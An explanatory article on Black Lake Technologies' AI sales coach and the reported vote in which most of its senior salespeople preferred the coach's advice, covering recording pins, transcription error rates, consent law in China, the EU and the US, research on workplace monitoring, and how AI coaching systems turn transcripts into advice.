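# Black Lake's AI sales coach and the vote of its senior salespeople

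## What Fortune reported, and what Black Lake is

Black Lake Technologies is a Shanghai software company that sells factory-management programs and AI agents to manufacturers, most of them small. In September 2026 the American business magazine Fortune reported on a contest that Black Lake's founder and chief executive, Yuxiang Zhou, had held in the company's sales department. The contest compared advice from an AI coach, software that analyses workers' conversations and tells them how to do better, with advice from the company's most experienced sales leader, a manager who reviews salespeople's work and advises them. Seven out of ten of Black Lake's most senior salespeople voted for the software's advice.

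Sales coaching is an ordinary part of management. A sales leader sits in on a salesperson's meeting with a customer, listens to a call or reads notes, and then suggests changes, such as asking about the budget earlier or waiting for the customer to ask before offering a discount. Much of the leader's authority comes from having sold for longer than the people who get the advice. The vote is interesting because the voters were veterans too, and one might expect veterans to be hard to impress with a machine's advice about selling.

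### The episode

The account comes from Nicholas Gordon (2026), in *Black Lake founder Yuxiang Zhou pitted an AI agent against his top sales coach*, which Fortune published on 13 September. Five days earlier Zhou had spoken at the Fortune Leaders Forum in Macau, on a panel about how an executive's job should change if AI can handle both reasoning and execution. The other panelists were the chief strategy officer of the design agency IDEO and a regional managing director of Wipro, the Indian technology services company.

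The sales coach began with Zhou's complaint about the company's customer relationship management (CRM) software, where salespeople log whom they met, what the customer wanted and what should happen next. Zhou said a whole day of client conversations was reduced to "a very subjective one paragraph", which the sales leader then read and analysed. That paragraph depends on what the salesperson remembers and is willing to write down for a boss. If the salesperson misread a customer, the mistake will go into the paragraph, and a leader who sees nothing else has little chance of catching it.

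To get around the paragraph, Black Lake gave its salespeople a pin that recorded their conversations and location. It fed the conversations into an AI agent that Gordon describes as "trained to act like a coach".

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over several steps. It is built on a large language model, a system that has learned to read and write language from large amounts of text. A plain chatbot answers one message at a time, while an agent can work through a longer job. A coaching agent might go through a day's conversations, pick out the moments where a sale went well or badly, and write the salesperson a note about them. Nobody outside the company can say whether Black Lake's agent worked in that order. The word "trained" is also ambiguous. It can mean that engineers adjusted the model itself on examples of coaching or, more loosely, that they wrote instructions telling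 an existing model to behave like a coach.

The company then held a contest between the AI coach and its most experienced sales leader. Gordon covers it only in the article's first sentence, which gives the result as seven out of ten, and he does not describe how the company ran it. The rest of what he reports from Zhou is about management more broadly, including Zhou's remarks that agents now make many of his decisions and that motivating a sales team still takes a person.

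### From factory data to AI agents

Black Lake is Zhou's second company. The first, MadaData, dates from 2015, when Zhou, a Dartmouth graduate and former investment banker, returned to China with two high school friends to sell data analysis to factories. The plan failed because most of the factories they visited had no data to analyse, according to *Yuxiang Zhou hired food delivery riders to sell AI to factories* (Gordon, 2026), a profile that Fortune ran on 2 October. As the founders were winding up the company, a group of young factory owners came to their rescue. These owners had taken over their families' businesses and faced smaller and faster orders than their parents had.

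Zhou then took a job on a plastic-injection line at a cosmetics factory and timed what happened between batches. He counted one useful hour in a six-hour changeover. He blamed the other five on poor flow of information and on "subjective decision-making". Years later, he also used the word "subjective" for the paragraph in the CRM.

He founded Black Lake in 2016. Its early product gave factories a systematic way to record what happened on the shop floor. TechNode's *Eight Years, Two Tech Booms, One Factory Problem* (2026) recounts that in 2018 the company was developing a platform for production data and experimenting on the side with blockchain to make production records more reliable and with image recognition for quality control. Its main product today is a cloud system that tracks orders, schedules, materials and output. Since 2023 it has also been developing AI agents that make some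 of the decisions the older software only recorded.

The best-documented of these agents reads technical drawings. When a customer sends a factory a drawing of a part, an experienced engineer normally identifies the components, materials and dimensions, then works out the sequence of machining steps as a basis for the price. Black Lake's agent does this in about a minute, while an engineer may need hours, and the company puts its accuracy above 95%. *黑湖科技携工业Agent参展WAIC2026 今年AI相关收入增长明显*, an 18 July 2026 article in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), gives the same figure for sites already using the agent but does not explain how the company measured it. Other agents quote prices, purchase materials, schedule production, check quality and follow orders through the factory.

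A Black Lake manager told the same newspaper that conventional industrial software records information and keeps people coordinated, but pricing an order or scheduling a line still depends on the experience of engineers and frontline workers. The manager said the agents are meant to turn that experience into something a system can use. The sales coach applies nearly the same idea to a sales leader's experience, since a CRM also keeps records but the judgement about what a salesperson should do next comes from one veteran. Zhou does not draw this connection in Fortune's account of the contest, but it makes the experiment look more like the company trying its own product idea on itself than a stunt. None of the agents in the newspaper's list coaches salespeople, so the coach was probably an internal tool, at least as of July.

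### Money and size

Information about the company's finances comes mainly from the company itself. In April 2026 it raised nearly 1 billion yuan (146.5 million US dollars) in a Series D round, typically a late stage of private fundraising. Xu (2026), in *China's Heihu Network Raises USD146.5 Million to Hasten Industrial AI Deployment*, uses the firm's Chinese name, Heihu ("black lake"), and reports that it did not reveal the investors. ITBear科技资讯's *黑湖科技周宇翔：年营收增速超70%，规模化创新筑牢盈利护城河*, a Chinese report on Zhou's appearance at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June, puts the valuation after the round above 7 billion yuan, about a billion dollars.

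Black Lake says it has been profitable since 2025. Fortune's profile and Xu's report put its revenue growth above 60% a year, and the report from Dalian puts it above 70%. The research firm International Data Corporation ranks it first in China for cloud-based production-management software, with 53% of the market.

Counts of Black Lake's customers differ. The latest dated figure is 35,000 factories, 95% of them small or medium-sized, from Wong (2026), *Black Lake CEO's strategy to sell AI solutions to factories*, an interview that the South China Morning Post published on 27 July 2026. Reports from April, June and mid-July all give 40,000 or more. An undated company profile, the World Economic Forum's *Black Lake Technologies*, gives "nearly 40,000" and names Tesla and McDonald's among the customers. Part of the gap may arise because some counts include every factory Black Lake has ever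 served and others include only current customers. That would fit Xu's wording in April, though the Securities Times gives 40,000 as the current number. The difference hardly matters for the sales contest, because either way the company has tens of thousands of mostly small customers that someone has to find.

Zhou said in Dalian that a single product costs Black Lake 50 to 100 million yuan to develop, and that selling a standard product to a very large number of factories spreads that cost thinly enough to keep prices low and margins high. The model is sensible, but it needs an unusually large sales force for a software firm.

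### The people who sell

Zhou first hired salespeople from SAP and Siemens, two large Western suppliers of business and industrial software. They suited the big corporate clients Black Lake started with. But when the company turned to China's roughly four million small factories, these salespeople could not get past the security guard and the guard dogs, Zhou told Gordon.

So he recruited food delivery riders from Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me. Riders already knew the workshops' back entrances and layouts, and how to reach the owner. In the July interview, Zhou said that good college graduates are thin-skinned and linger outside the factory, while a rider hands the guard a cigarette and walks in. Wong puts the number of recruits at more than 420.

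The riders lacked knowledge of the product. Every new hire went through what Zhou calls a "devil boot camp," five days of 14-hour training sessions with an exam each day. Recruits also had to close one contract over the phone by the last day, and about half passed the camp.

This background helps explain why Zhou wanted a different kind of coaching. Seventy hours is little time to learn factory software, so these salespeople must have learned most of what they know about selling it on the job. Much of this work happens face to face in workshops, where no phone system records the conversation. Unless a leader comes along, the office may learn about the visit only from the paragraph in the CRM, and with more than 420 people in the field, leaders cannot come along often. A coach that hears every conversation is more useful to a company like this than to one with a dozen account managers and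 a sales director who knows all their clients.

It also bears on who voted, which the reporting leaves unclear. Wong describes the entire sales team as boot-camp graduates, which would make the senior salespeople former riders who had done well. But Black Lake sold to large companies before small ones and still has some very large customers, so a few of its longest-serving people may come from the earlier, more corporate generation. Gordon does not say whether any do, or whether "most senior" refers to rank, years of service or sales. A former courier who has sold software for three years would judge sales advice by quite different standards from a former SAP account manager with twenty years' experience.

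### A thin record

Zhou, the founder, is the only person with knowledge of the contest who has spoken about it publicly. Gordon quotes him directly on the CRM and on AI in management, but describes the pin, the agent and the vote without quoting him. Gordon also interviewed Zhou in Macau on the day of the panel, so the story of the vote may come from the panel or the interview. Nobody who voted appears in the article, and neither does the sales leader who lost.

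The article leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. It does not name the device or the language model, and it gives no date for the test. The date matters because language models improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that a test in early 2025 would have involved a very different model from one in the summer of 2026. The article also omits the question put to the voters, the advice they compared, and any sales figures from before or after the test. A reader can only infer how the pin and the agent worked, using other companies' fuller descriptions of similar systems.

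Other coverage adds nothing to this. ChinaTechNews.com's *China startup Black Lake's AI sales coach beat its most experienced leader* (2026) appeared on the same day as Fortune's article and repeats its text, so the two count as one source. Its title, which Fortune also uses as a page title, overstates the story, because "beat" suggests a measured performance and the text reports a vote about advice. 中财网's *外卖骑手化身AI销售 黑湖科技探寻工业AI突破* (2026), a short Chinese item on a finance portal, matches Fortune's October profile. It covers the riders and the boot camp but does not mention the coach. Any fuller account from Zhou or Black Lake, in either language, is hard to find.

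Zhou also has a commercial interest in the story, because his company supplies AI agents to factories. A story in which an agent outdoes an experienced human expert is good advertising, especially in front of a room of executives. This is a reason for caution about the details, but probably not for doubting that the vote took place. More than 420 salespeople are in a position to know if their founder made it up, and he also limited his claims for AI, saying on the same panel that the technology's real breakthrough, its "Google moment", had not happened yet.

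## The recording pin, what it captures and whose consent it needs

Zhou complained that the CRM gave the sales leader too little information. A salesperson's one-paragraph summary can leave out a lot. In an invented example, a salesperson visits a workshop that makes metal brackets and writes afterwards that the owner liked the product, found it expensive and wants to hear from him next week. A recording of the same visit might include the owner asking twice whether his older workers could manage the software on a phone, and the salesperson bringing up a discount before anyone had mentioned price. It might also include the owner's wife, who keeps the accounts, saying that they bought a system three years ago and nobody used it.

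A leader who read only the salesperson's paragraph would think price was the obstacle and perhaps approve a bigger discount. With the recording, the leader would see that the couple were afraid of wasting money twice, and would send the salesperson back to show the software to the workers. The salesperson wrote the paragraph honestly but needs coaching on the mistaken belief behind it.

Recorded sales visits produce more text than a leader can read. Suppose a salesperson makes four visits a day of 40 minutes each, and the people in the room speak 150 words a minute between them. Each visit produces 6,000 words, and the day produces 24,000. Twenty salespeople would produce 480,000 words a day, which would take a leader 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Black Lake's 420 or more recruits would produce about ten million. A leader can sample a few visits, but a company that wants to use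 all of them needs software to read the transcripts.

### From the microphone to the customer's file

Whatever device Black Lake used, the wearable recorders on sale in 2026 have nearly the same parts, according to *AI录音设备，正在争夺“最懂你”的位置*, a November 2026 market survey by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Thin devices use miniature microphones that cost less than 10 yuan each. The lightest wearables have room for only two, while a card-shaped recorder can hold a row of them, which helps software separate a voice from the noise around it. Makers of pins accept poorer sound so that people will wear the device all day. One wearable from the electronics maker Anker weighs 10 grams and can be worn as a pendant or a magnetic button.

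Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes a typical current design. One component converts the sound into numbers, another puts those numbers into a form a large language model can process, and the model writes the text piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. Users can also supply a summary of the situation or a list of terms to expect. A factory-software company would presumably list its products, its customers and the names of common machines. This kind of recogniser can use the meaning of a sentence to choose between two words that sound alike, but it can also write a fluent phrase that nobody spoke if the sound is bad enough.

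The software also has to separate the speakers. "I can't go below thirty thousand" could be a salesperson holding a price or a customer describing a budget, and a coach that mixes up the two will praise or criticise the wrong thing. Software can split a transcript into speaker one and speaker two by comparing the voices within the recording, but it usually needs a stored sample, or voiceprint, to put a name to a voice. 钛媒体's *Echo 创始人邹皓：硬件负责收集声音，AI负责创造价值*, a profile of a start-up that sells an 8-gram recorder worn on the chest, reports that the company's software labels strangers "passer-by one" and "passer-by two" unless they have recorded a sample and agreed to its use.

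Next, the system has to match the conversation to a customer. It can compare the time and place of the recording with the appointments and addresses in the CRM, so that a conversation recorded at 10:20 outside a factory goes into that factory's file. This may be why Black Lake's pin recorded location. Location also shows a manager whether the salesperson turned up, and Fortune does not say what the company used it for. Coordinates alone would often fail to identify the customer in an industrial building with a dozen workshops on different floors, so the software would need a diary entry or a name from the conversation.

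Four visits take up about 40 megabytes as compressed speech and a small fraction of one megabyte as text, so storing them costs little. Deciding whether to keep the audio at all is harder. Echo's system deletes it as soon as the transcript exists, so nobody can replay a conversation. That protects everyone on the recording, but it also removes the only way to check a doubtful line, which matters more for a sales coach than for a diary.

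### How often the transcript is wrong

Engineers measure a transcript against a careful human one and count three kinds of mistake. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken.

Suppose a customer says, "Our budget is fifteen thousand yuan and I cannot go any higher before the new year so wait until then." The software writes "fifty" for "fifteen", drops "any" and adds a second "the". That is three mistakes in 20 words, an error rate of 15%.

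Two of the mistakes are harmless, but transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" reverses the advice. If the software package costs 30,000 yuan, a customer with 15,000 cannot buy it this year, and a sensible coach would suggest a smaller package or a call after the holiday. A customer with 50,000 can easily afford it, so the coach would tell the salesperson to stop offering discounts. If "fifty" had been the only mistake, the error rate would have been just 5%, but the advice would have been equally wrong. Mandarin numbers can be confused in the same way, because fourteen is *shísì*, forty is *sìshí*, and many people in southern China pronounce *sh* as *s*.

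Researchers usually count errors in Chinese transcripts by character instead of by word, because written Chinese puts no spaces between words. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses this character error rate to compare systems on 16 Chinese dialects. Its results and the Tencent team's test of seven Chinese systems, two of them Tencent's own, give a fair idea of how accurate transcripts were in autumn 2026.

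| Speech | Character error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin read aloud in quiet conditions | 1.0–2.1% | *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* |
| Mandarin meetings, microphone close to the speaker | 5.5–7.9% | *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* |
| The same kind of meetings, microphone at a distance | 21.3–34.2% | *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* |
| Northeastern (Dongbei) speech | 5.2% | Liao and colleagues |
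| Cantonese | 7.2% | Liao and colleagues |
| Wu, the dialect group of Shanghai and much of Zhejiang | 17.4% | Liao and colleagues |
| Hakka | 31.0% | Liao and colleagues |

The gap between near and distant microphones matters most for a pin because it sits a hand's width from the salesperson's mouth and a metre or more from the customer's. The transcript will therefore tend to be least accurate for the customer, whose words the company most wants. If the customer speaks 3,000 of the 6,000 words in a visit and the software gets one in five wrong, the transcript will have 600 errors in the customer's words. Meetings are a hard test because people talk over each other, so the software should do better with a quiet conversation between two people, though it could do worse beside a running press.

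The dialect figures are averages for the three best teams in a competition that limited them to approved data. When teams could also use their own data, the leading team cut its error across all 16 dialects from 11.1% to 7.4%, so a good commercial product may beat the numbers in the table. Still, the gap between Mandarin and dialect is real. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) reports error rates of 2.9% on Mandarin and 11.6% on dialects for a single system. How much this hurts Black Lake depends on how many owners switch to Mandarin for a salesperson from another province, and probably a great many do.

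*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) points out that averages also hide trouble with technical vocabulary. The Tencent team tested words that are easily confused with similar-sounding ones, and the best system recovered only 62% of them from the surrounding sentence. The best score was 84% in business dialogues with the earlier turns supplied. Surnames and the names of machines, parts and rival products are likely to fall into this group.

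An error rate gives a mistake in "the" the same weight as a mistake in "fifteen", so it is a poor measure of whether a transcript is fit for coaching. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) adds a more useful check for dialects: a language model scores each output from 0 to 10 on how well it preserves the meaning, including numbers, negations and names. The system in that test translates Shanghai, Suzhou, Ningbo and several other local varieties into standard Mandarin instead of transcribing them as spoken. That is fine for sales coaching, which depends on what the customer meant.

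People also repeat themselves in conversation, which helps. A customer who cares about a budget will mention it more than once, and software that reads the whole visit can detect that "fifty" doesn't fit with the rest. The dangerous mistake is mishearing a number that someone says only once, far from the microphone, when either version would be believable.

### What a microphone misses

Even a perfect transcript leaves out much of a sales visit. It may include "this one always jams" but not which machine the owner was pointing at, a frown at the price list, or the idle machines along the back wall. It also loses tone of voice, which software can analyse only from the audio. Zhou's salespeople get past the factory guard with a cigarette, and the pin would record perhaps a few words of that exchange. In China, much of the follow-up also happens in text messages, which a pin cannot pick up.

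Echo's founder, Zou Hao (邹皓), argues for recording sound. In 钛媒体's profile, he says an assistant learns little about someone by following them around the shops all day, but learns how they think from one meeting together. That is persuasive for office work but weaker for a factory visit, where the state of the shop floor may be the best evidence of what the customer needs, and an experienced leader who comes along sees it at a glance.

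People may also speak differently when they know they are being recorded. An owner might not mention a rival's offer or paying a supplier in cash, and a salesperson might stick to the approved script. The recording would then be accurate but not representative of unrecorded visits.

### How common these devices are

Recorders with AI features have become an ordinary consumer product. Online sales of voice recorders in China reached 140 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's market survey, and the average price rose from 335 yuan in January to 386 in March. Those sales amount to roughly 390,000 devices, though not all of them are wearable. Plaud, whose recording card sticks to the back of a phone, says it has shipped more than two million devices worldwide. Its largest subscription market is Japan, which the survey attributes to an office culture that values written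 records. In November 2026 Apple began testing a feature that summarises a whole day's conversations, which may soon make a separate device unnecessary.

The buyers that journalists describe are mostly office workers and students. 王 and 吴 (2026), in *从30分钟到3分钟生成初稿 AI录音卡成“效率秘籍”走俏市场*, visited a recorder shop in Hangzhou, where an assistant listed lawyers, journalists and many students among the customers. Sales of the series from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, had reached 40,000. Some users complained that they had to pay extra for transcription beyond a monthly allowance. A salesperson with four visits a day would need about 53 hours of transcription a month.

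Nobody seems to have counted how many sales teams wear recorders, but suppliers are marketing them. *中科柏诚 AI+Sales* (今日热点网, 2026), a supplier's notice from July 2026, offers recording badges to banks, car dealers and cosmetic clinics. *聆海智能发布 LIVVO.AI 企业级对话智能平台，此前已完成千万级天使轮融资* (中金在线, 2026), a company announcement, describes a recorder for customer visits that lets managers see objections, promises and mentions of competitors across a team. These documents show that Black Lake's idea is not unusual, but they are advertising and give no evidence of how many firms have adopted it. There are also signs of demand from salespeople themselves. Some of Echo's customers are salespeople who use the recorder to write their own daily and weekly reports, the chore that produced Zhou's subjective paragraph.

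Permission is a more serious obstacle than cost, which is unlikely to deter anyone. The market survey found magnetic recorders for as little as 199 yuan. A more usual entry price is 499 yuan. At that price, equipping 420 salespeople would cost about 210,000 yuan, very little for a company that had just raised nearly a billion.

### Consent in China

Fortune does not report how Black Lake obtained consent from its staff or their customers. A short article about a conference panel was unlikely to cover this, and the omission doesn't suggest that the company broke a law. But the rules it had to follow are public.

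The main law is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is an English translation. The law covers any recorded information about an identifiable person. That includes a factory owner's voice and his remarks about his finances, even when he is buying software for his business. The law's exemption for personal and family affairs does not extend to an employer that collects its staff's conversations.

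A company needs consent or one of several other legal grounds. For employees, the relevant alternative is that the company needs the information to manage staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a lawful collective contract. Coaching is plausibly staff management, but it is more doubtful that coaching needs a recording of every conversation, since sales leaders coached people for a long time without one. Whichever ground the company relies on, it must tell staff what it collects, why, how, and how long it will keep it, and collect no more than the purpose requires.

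The law is stricter about sensitive personal information, which includes biometric data and the tracking of a person's location. A company may handle such data only for a specific purpose and only when sufficiently necessary. It must explain the effect on the person, protect the data strictly and assess the risks in advance. It must also obtain separate consent, meaning that the person agrees to this use specifically rather than signing a long general form. Black Lake's pin therefore faces stricter rules for recording location than for recording sound, even though most people would mind the sound recording more.

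The law doesn't require general consent when another ground applies, such as staff management, but its wording leaves it unclear whether location tracking still needs separate consent. A careful employer would ask for separate signed consent anyway and switch off the tracking outside working hours.

Location tracking is sensitive under the law whether or not the device has a microphone, but managers do not always see it that way. In November 2026 street cleaners in Guangzhou began wearing electronic badges that track where they are, according to 黄河新闻网's *广州环卫工人开始佩戴智能电子工牌，管理方回应* (2026). An official from the district's sanitation office told critics that the badges cannot invade anyone's privacy because they record neither sound nor video. He or she also compared them to clocking in, which has some force for a badge that only confirms attendance.

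Lu Yutong (卢煜彤), a law lecturer at Renmin University, says voiceprints are sensitive information and need separate consent. In *当智能眼镜成为“行走的摄像头”，隐私边界如何守住？* (2026), a report on smart glasses in the national workers' newspaper 工人日报, she also criticised manufacturers for bundling every permission into one agreement. A sales team could avoid part of the problem by labelling the other voice "customer" and storing no voiceprint for it.

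Recording customers is harder to justify than recording staff, because the staff-management ground does not apply to people who do not work for the company. The law also allows a company to handle information that it needs to conclude a contract with the person, but companies can sell software without recording anyone, so the recording needs consent. Fu Yongsheng (付永生), a Shanghai lawyer, sets out the usual standard in *上海一温泉馆直播时被指拍到顾客人脸 记者实地探访* (唐 and 林, 2026), a report about a bathhouse whose livestream had shown customers' faces. A business that collects consumers' information must state the purpose, method and scope and get their agreement. The bathhouse broadcast video to strangers, which is a much graver intrusion than a sales recording, but the duty to ask is similar.

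The salesperson would have to say near the start of a visit that the pin is on and what the company does with the recording. That is easy with a customer of two years but awkward for a former delivery rider who has just talked his way past the guard and has perhaps a minute to interest the owner. It gets more complicated if workers join the conversation or if the owner later withdraws his consent, as the law allows.

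Hidden recording can also involve criminal law, since China bans the unlicensed production and sale of eavesdropping equipment. In 央视新闻's *车钥匙、胸牌……可能正在“偷拍”你！* (2026), a state television report on covert devices, criminal justice professor Xie Shu (谢澍) explained that disguise and the lack of a working indicator help distinguish illegal equipment from ordinary recorders. Echo's device has a deliberately bright light for this reason. People who see the light can know that something is recording, but someone still needs to tell them who will get the recording and why.

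Newer rules for wearables are mostly voluntary. In June 2026 ten companies, including Huawei, signed a privacy pledge for AI glasses, drafted under the guidance of a department of the industry ministry. The pledge does not cover pins. Lu wants binding standards for recording indicators and encryption. Chinese court rulings from 2025 or 2026 on employers who make salespeople wear recorders are hard to find, so one can only guess how a judge would treat the staff-management ground.

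### Europe and the United States

European Union law would make the same project slower. EU data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their boss, so employers rarely rely on staff consent alone and have to justify the recording as proportionate to a legitimate interest. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without permission can be a crime, and a works council has a say over technology that monitors staff. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could cover a coach that told a salesperson he had sounded nervous, but it would not cover one that worked only from the words.

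In the United States, whose consent the pin needs depends on the state. Federal law permits a recording if one participant agrees, and the salesperson can be that participant. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, require everyone in a private conversation to agree. A salesperson can therefore lawfully record a customer in New York without telling them, but doing the same in Los Angeles may be unlawful. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) reported in August that software that takes notes in online meetings has run into the same differences between state laws.

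### What monitoring does to workers

Employers have reasonable arguments for recording. Without recordings, managers of field staff must coach from what salespeople tell them, and new recruits, who most need help, are the least able to describe what went wrong. A recording can also settle a dispute over what a salesperson promised, and it can spare staff paperwork if software fills in the CRM from the transcript.

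Research gives little support to the idea that monitoring by itself makes people work better. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found practically no relationship between monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Stress was slightly higher under monitoring (a correlation of 0.11), but monitoring accounted for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. Workers took monitoring better when employers were open about it and intruded less. Most of this research predates coaches built on language models, and much of the older monitoring only counted or timed what people did. A recording that leads to useful advice could do more good than a count of phone calls, but it is also more intrusive because it captures everything a person says.

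What the company does with the recording may matter as much as the recording itself. Tsai's *AI-Powered Performance Feedback* distinguishes AI systems that help people develop from those that control them. In the call centres Tsai describes, software monitors staff continuously and ties the results to targets and discipline, at the risk of stress and disengagement. A health-technology start-up in the same study used AI to summarise colleagues' comments for conversations about strengths and growth, and the summaries did not directly trigger decisions on pay or discipline. These cases are illustrations and cannot show how common either pattern is. A sales pin could serve both purposes, since the same transcript can help a salesperson prepare for the next visit or help a manager build a case for firing him. Fortune does not report who at Black Lake could see the recordings or whether they affected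 anyone's pay.

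## How an AI coach turns a conversation into advice

Gordon's phrase "trained to act like a coach" could describe an afternoon's work or several months' work. Developers can write instructions for a general model, train it further on the company's conversations, or let it look things up in the company's documents. Many systems combine these methods, and Black Lake has not disclosed which it used.

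### Instructions, documents and further training

Written instructions are the cheapest method. The developer sends them to the model with each transcript and doesn't change the model. CommCoach, a research system in which managers rehearse difficult talks with a simulated employee, works this way. Wilhelm, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication*, built it on GPT-4 with a few lines of text that told the model to act as an expert leadership coach and evaluate the trainee's last message. Someone could adapt those lines for a sales coach in minutes, but it would have no information about Black Lake's products or prices.

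Retrieval fills that gap by searching the company's files before the model writes anything and adding the relevant passages to the model's instructions. For a factory visit, these might be the price list and notes from earlier visits. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's tool of the same name, which managers use to rehearse aloud for an upcoming annual review. The tool sets up each session using a store of company policies and role guidelines. The files are also easy to keep current, because a new price list takes effect as soon as someone uploads it.

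Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The best-documented sales example is Javo, an agent that sells through chat windows on websites. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, started from an open model and trained it on 4.6 million conversations with customers. The model first learned to write the seller's next message from the conversation so far. It then learned from pairs of seller messages taken from similar points in different conversations, one followed by progress, such as a booking, and the other by the customer stalling or leaving. It was also trained on examples of limits, such as offering no discount outside the shop's policy. Javo also uses retrieval and written instructions.

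Black Lake could not easily copy this. If 420 salespeople each made four visits a day, they would need more than ten years to record 4.6 million conversations. But smaller projects are possible. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, trained a simulated customer on just over 8,000 sales conversations, about a week of visits for a team that size. Examples of coaching would be harder to find. A recording of a visit does not include what a good sales leader would have told the salesperson afterwards, and Black Lake's leader had been working from one-paragraph notes. Instructions plus retrieval therefore seem the most likely design, though this is a guess.

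Jamie, an agent from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), resembles Black Lake's more closely than the rehearsal tools do. It coaches salespeople on real calls. Japjit Ghai, who leads BCG's AI work in sales, was the guest on the firm's podcast episode *How AI is Transforming Sales* (May 2026). The Next Web's *BCG is training its AI sales agent on what not to do* quotes him as saying there that his team studied the best sellers' call transcripts and also trained Jamie not to repeat the worst sellers' calls. He told Business Insider that Jamie draws on BCG's own expertise, the client's knowledge of its business and the client's recorded calls. After a call, the seller can get a personal scorecard.

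Including bad calls helps the system rule out habits that make no difference. If the best sellers all begin by asking about the customer's family, a system that studies only them may recommend the question, even if the worst sellers ask it just as often. Comparing the two groups does not remove the effect of luck, however. A top seller may have the district with the richest factories, where customers have half decided to buy before anyone arrives, and an agent could then learn that short visits with few questions work best. Comparing sellers with similar customers would help, but Ghai's published remarks do not cover whether BCG does this, or whether "trained" in Jamie's case means fine-tuning.

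### From transcript to comment

Any AI sales coach needs a transcript, facts about the product and a standard of good selling. Without a written standard, the model uses the general sales advice it learned in training.

Su and colleagues wrote a usable standard for grading models as sellers. It checks whether the customer expressed a willingness to buy and whether both sides agreed on a specific next step, as opposed to "I'll think about it". It also checks whether the seller learned the necessary facts, such as the budget, the competing offers and who makes the decision, and whether the customer's objections eased after a specific answer. Sellers get credit only for what shows up in the customer's own words, so a salesperson gets none for saying that a worry is settled. *AI-Salesman* (2025), a project on telephone sales, also grades factual correctness. A company would want that too, since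 a salesperson could otherwise score well by promising a feature that does not exist.

*SETU* (2026) describes a coaching system that grades spoken pitches. One seller of HR software told a chief executive when the company was founded and listed its modules for attendance, payroll and leave. The system scored the pitch 5.4 out of 10 for relevance, deducting points because the seller hadn't named a payroll problem, given a figure for the return on investment or asked for a next step. These deductions are more useful to a salesperson than the score. A better pitch opened with the cost of payroll errors, claimed a saving of up to 30% in administrative time and asked for a 15-minute demonstration on Thursday.

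The next step is to decide whether to comment. CommCoach does this with a separate request, which gives the model the scenario and the dialogue so far and allows it to answer only true or false. If the answer is false, the rehearsal continues. If it is true, the software sends a second request for the feedback itself. The separate check is sensible because a model asked for criticism will usually produce some, however good the conversation was. But the instructions give no criteria for stepping in, and two of the 17 managers who tried CommCoach thought its feedback came too early. Conversation Coach waits until the rehearsal is over and gives no feedback if there were fewer than three meaningful exchanges. A coach for factory visits would need a similar rule for when the guard sends the salesperson away after 20 seconds.

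Conversation Coach writes a summary, then describes what the manager did well and what could have gone better, with suggested rewording. CommCoach gives a short summary and a list of titled points. The manager can open any point and ask the coach about it, or rewrite the original message and see how the simulated employee reacts. For salespeople, discussing the feedback may be more valuable than rewriting the message, because they can supply facts that the microphone did not pick up.

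Wu and colleagues compared a single model that takes in and produces speech with a chain of three programs for speech recognition, language and voice. The single model typically began its reply after 1.4 seconds, and a ten-turn session cost about 5 US cents. The chain took 4.2 seconds and cost 39 cents, but Amazon chose it because it was much better at staying in character as the employee. A coach that comments after a visit does not need to reply within seconds. It can also send text, which would save the cost of the artificial voice, nearly half of the 39 cents.

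The Amazon team also tested whether models can detect when a manager reveals a confidential rating. Of 148 artificial conversations, 28 contained such a breach. Four models each detected all 28 and raised about two to five false alarms. Models are evidently good at checking a transcript against a definite rule, and a sales coach could check for unauthorised discounts in the same way. The test did not cover matters of judgement, such as whether a salesperson asked the right question.

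More than 40,000 managers used Conversation Coach in six months, but few asked for its advice. Managers finished the spoken conversation in 36% of the sessions in which they began one, and requested feedback after 23% of those finished conversations, or in about one session in twelve. Perhaps they valued the rehearsal more than the comments. The team has not shown that practice improves the real conversations.

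### An invented factory visit

In an invented example, a salesperson named Liu visits Chen, who owns a workshop that moulds plastic casings for rice cookers. Liu spends several minutes describing the software's modules for scheduling, materials and quality. Chen interrupts to say that a customer called him four times last week to ask where an order was. "The system does that too," Liu says, and goes back to talking about quality control.

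Chen asks what it costs. "Thirty thousand yuan a year," Liu says, "but I can probably get you ten percent off." Chen replies that his son deals with the computers and will be back on Thursday. Liu promises to send a brochure, and they agree to talk again soon.

That evening, Liu writes in the CRM: "Owner interested, but price is a concern. Sending brochure. Will follow up next week."

Chen only asked the price, and Liu lowered it without waiting for an answer. But as with the bracket workshop, a sales leader who has only the note will probably give advice about price, such as offering a smaller package or calculating how much money the software would save. Applying the standard from Su and colleagues to both documents shows how much the note leaves out.

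| Point in the standard | From the CRM note | From the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to buy | "Interested", in Liu's opinion | None expressed, but Chen described a problem that the software solves |
| Specific next step | A follow-up next week | None agreed, though the son is back on Thursday |
| Necessary facts | None | The son probably has a say; Liu did not ask about the budget |
| Objections | Price | None; Liu offered a discount unasked |

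With the transcript, a coach could write: "Chen told you his problem. A customer rang four times about one order, and you went back to quality control. Call him today and ask to come on Thursday, when his son is there. Show them both how to find an order on a phone. Don't mention the discount again unless they do."

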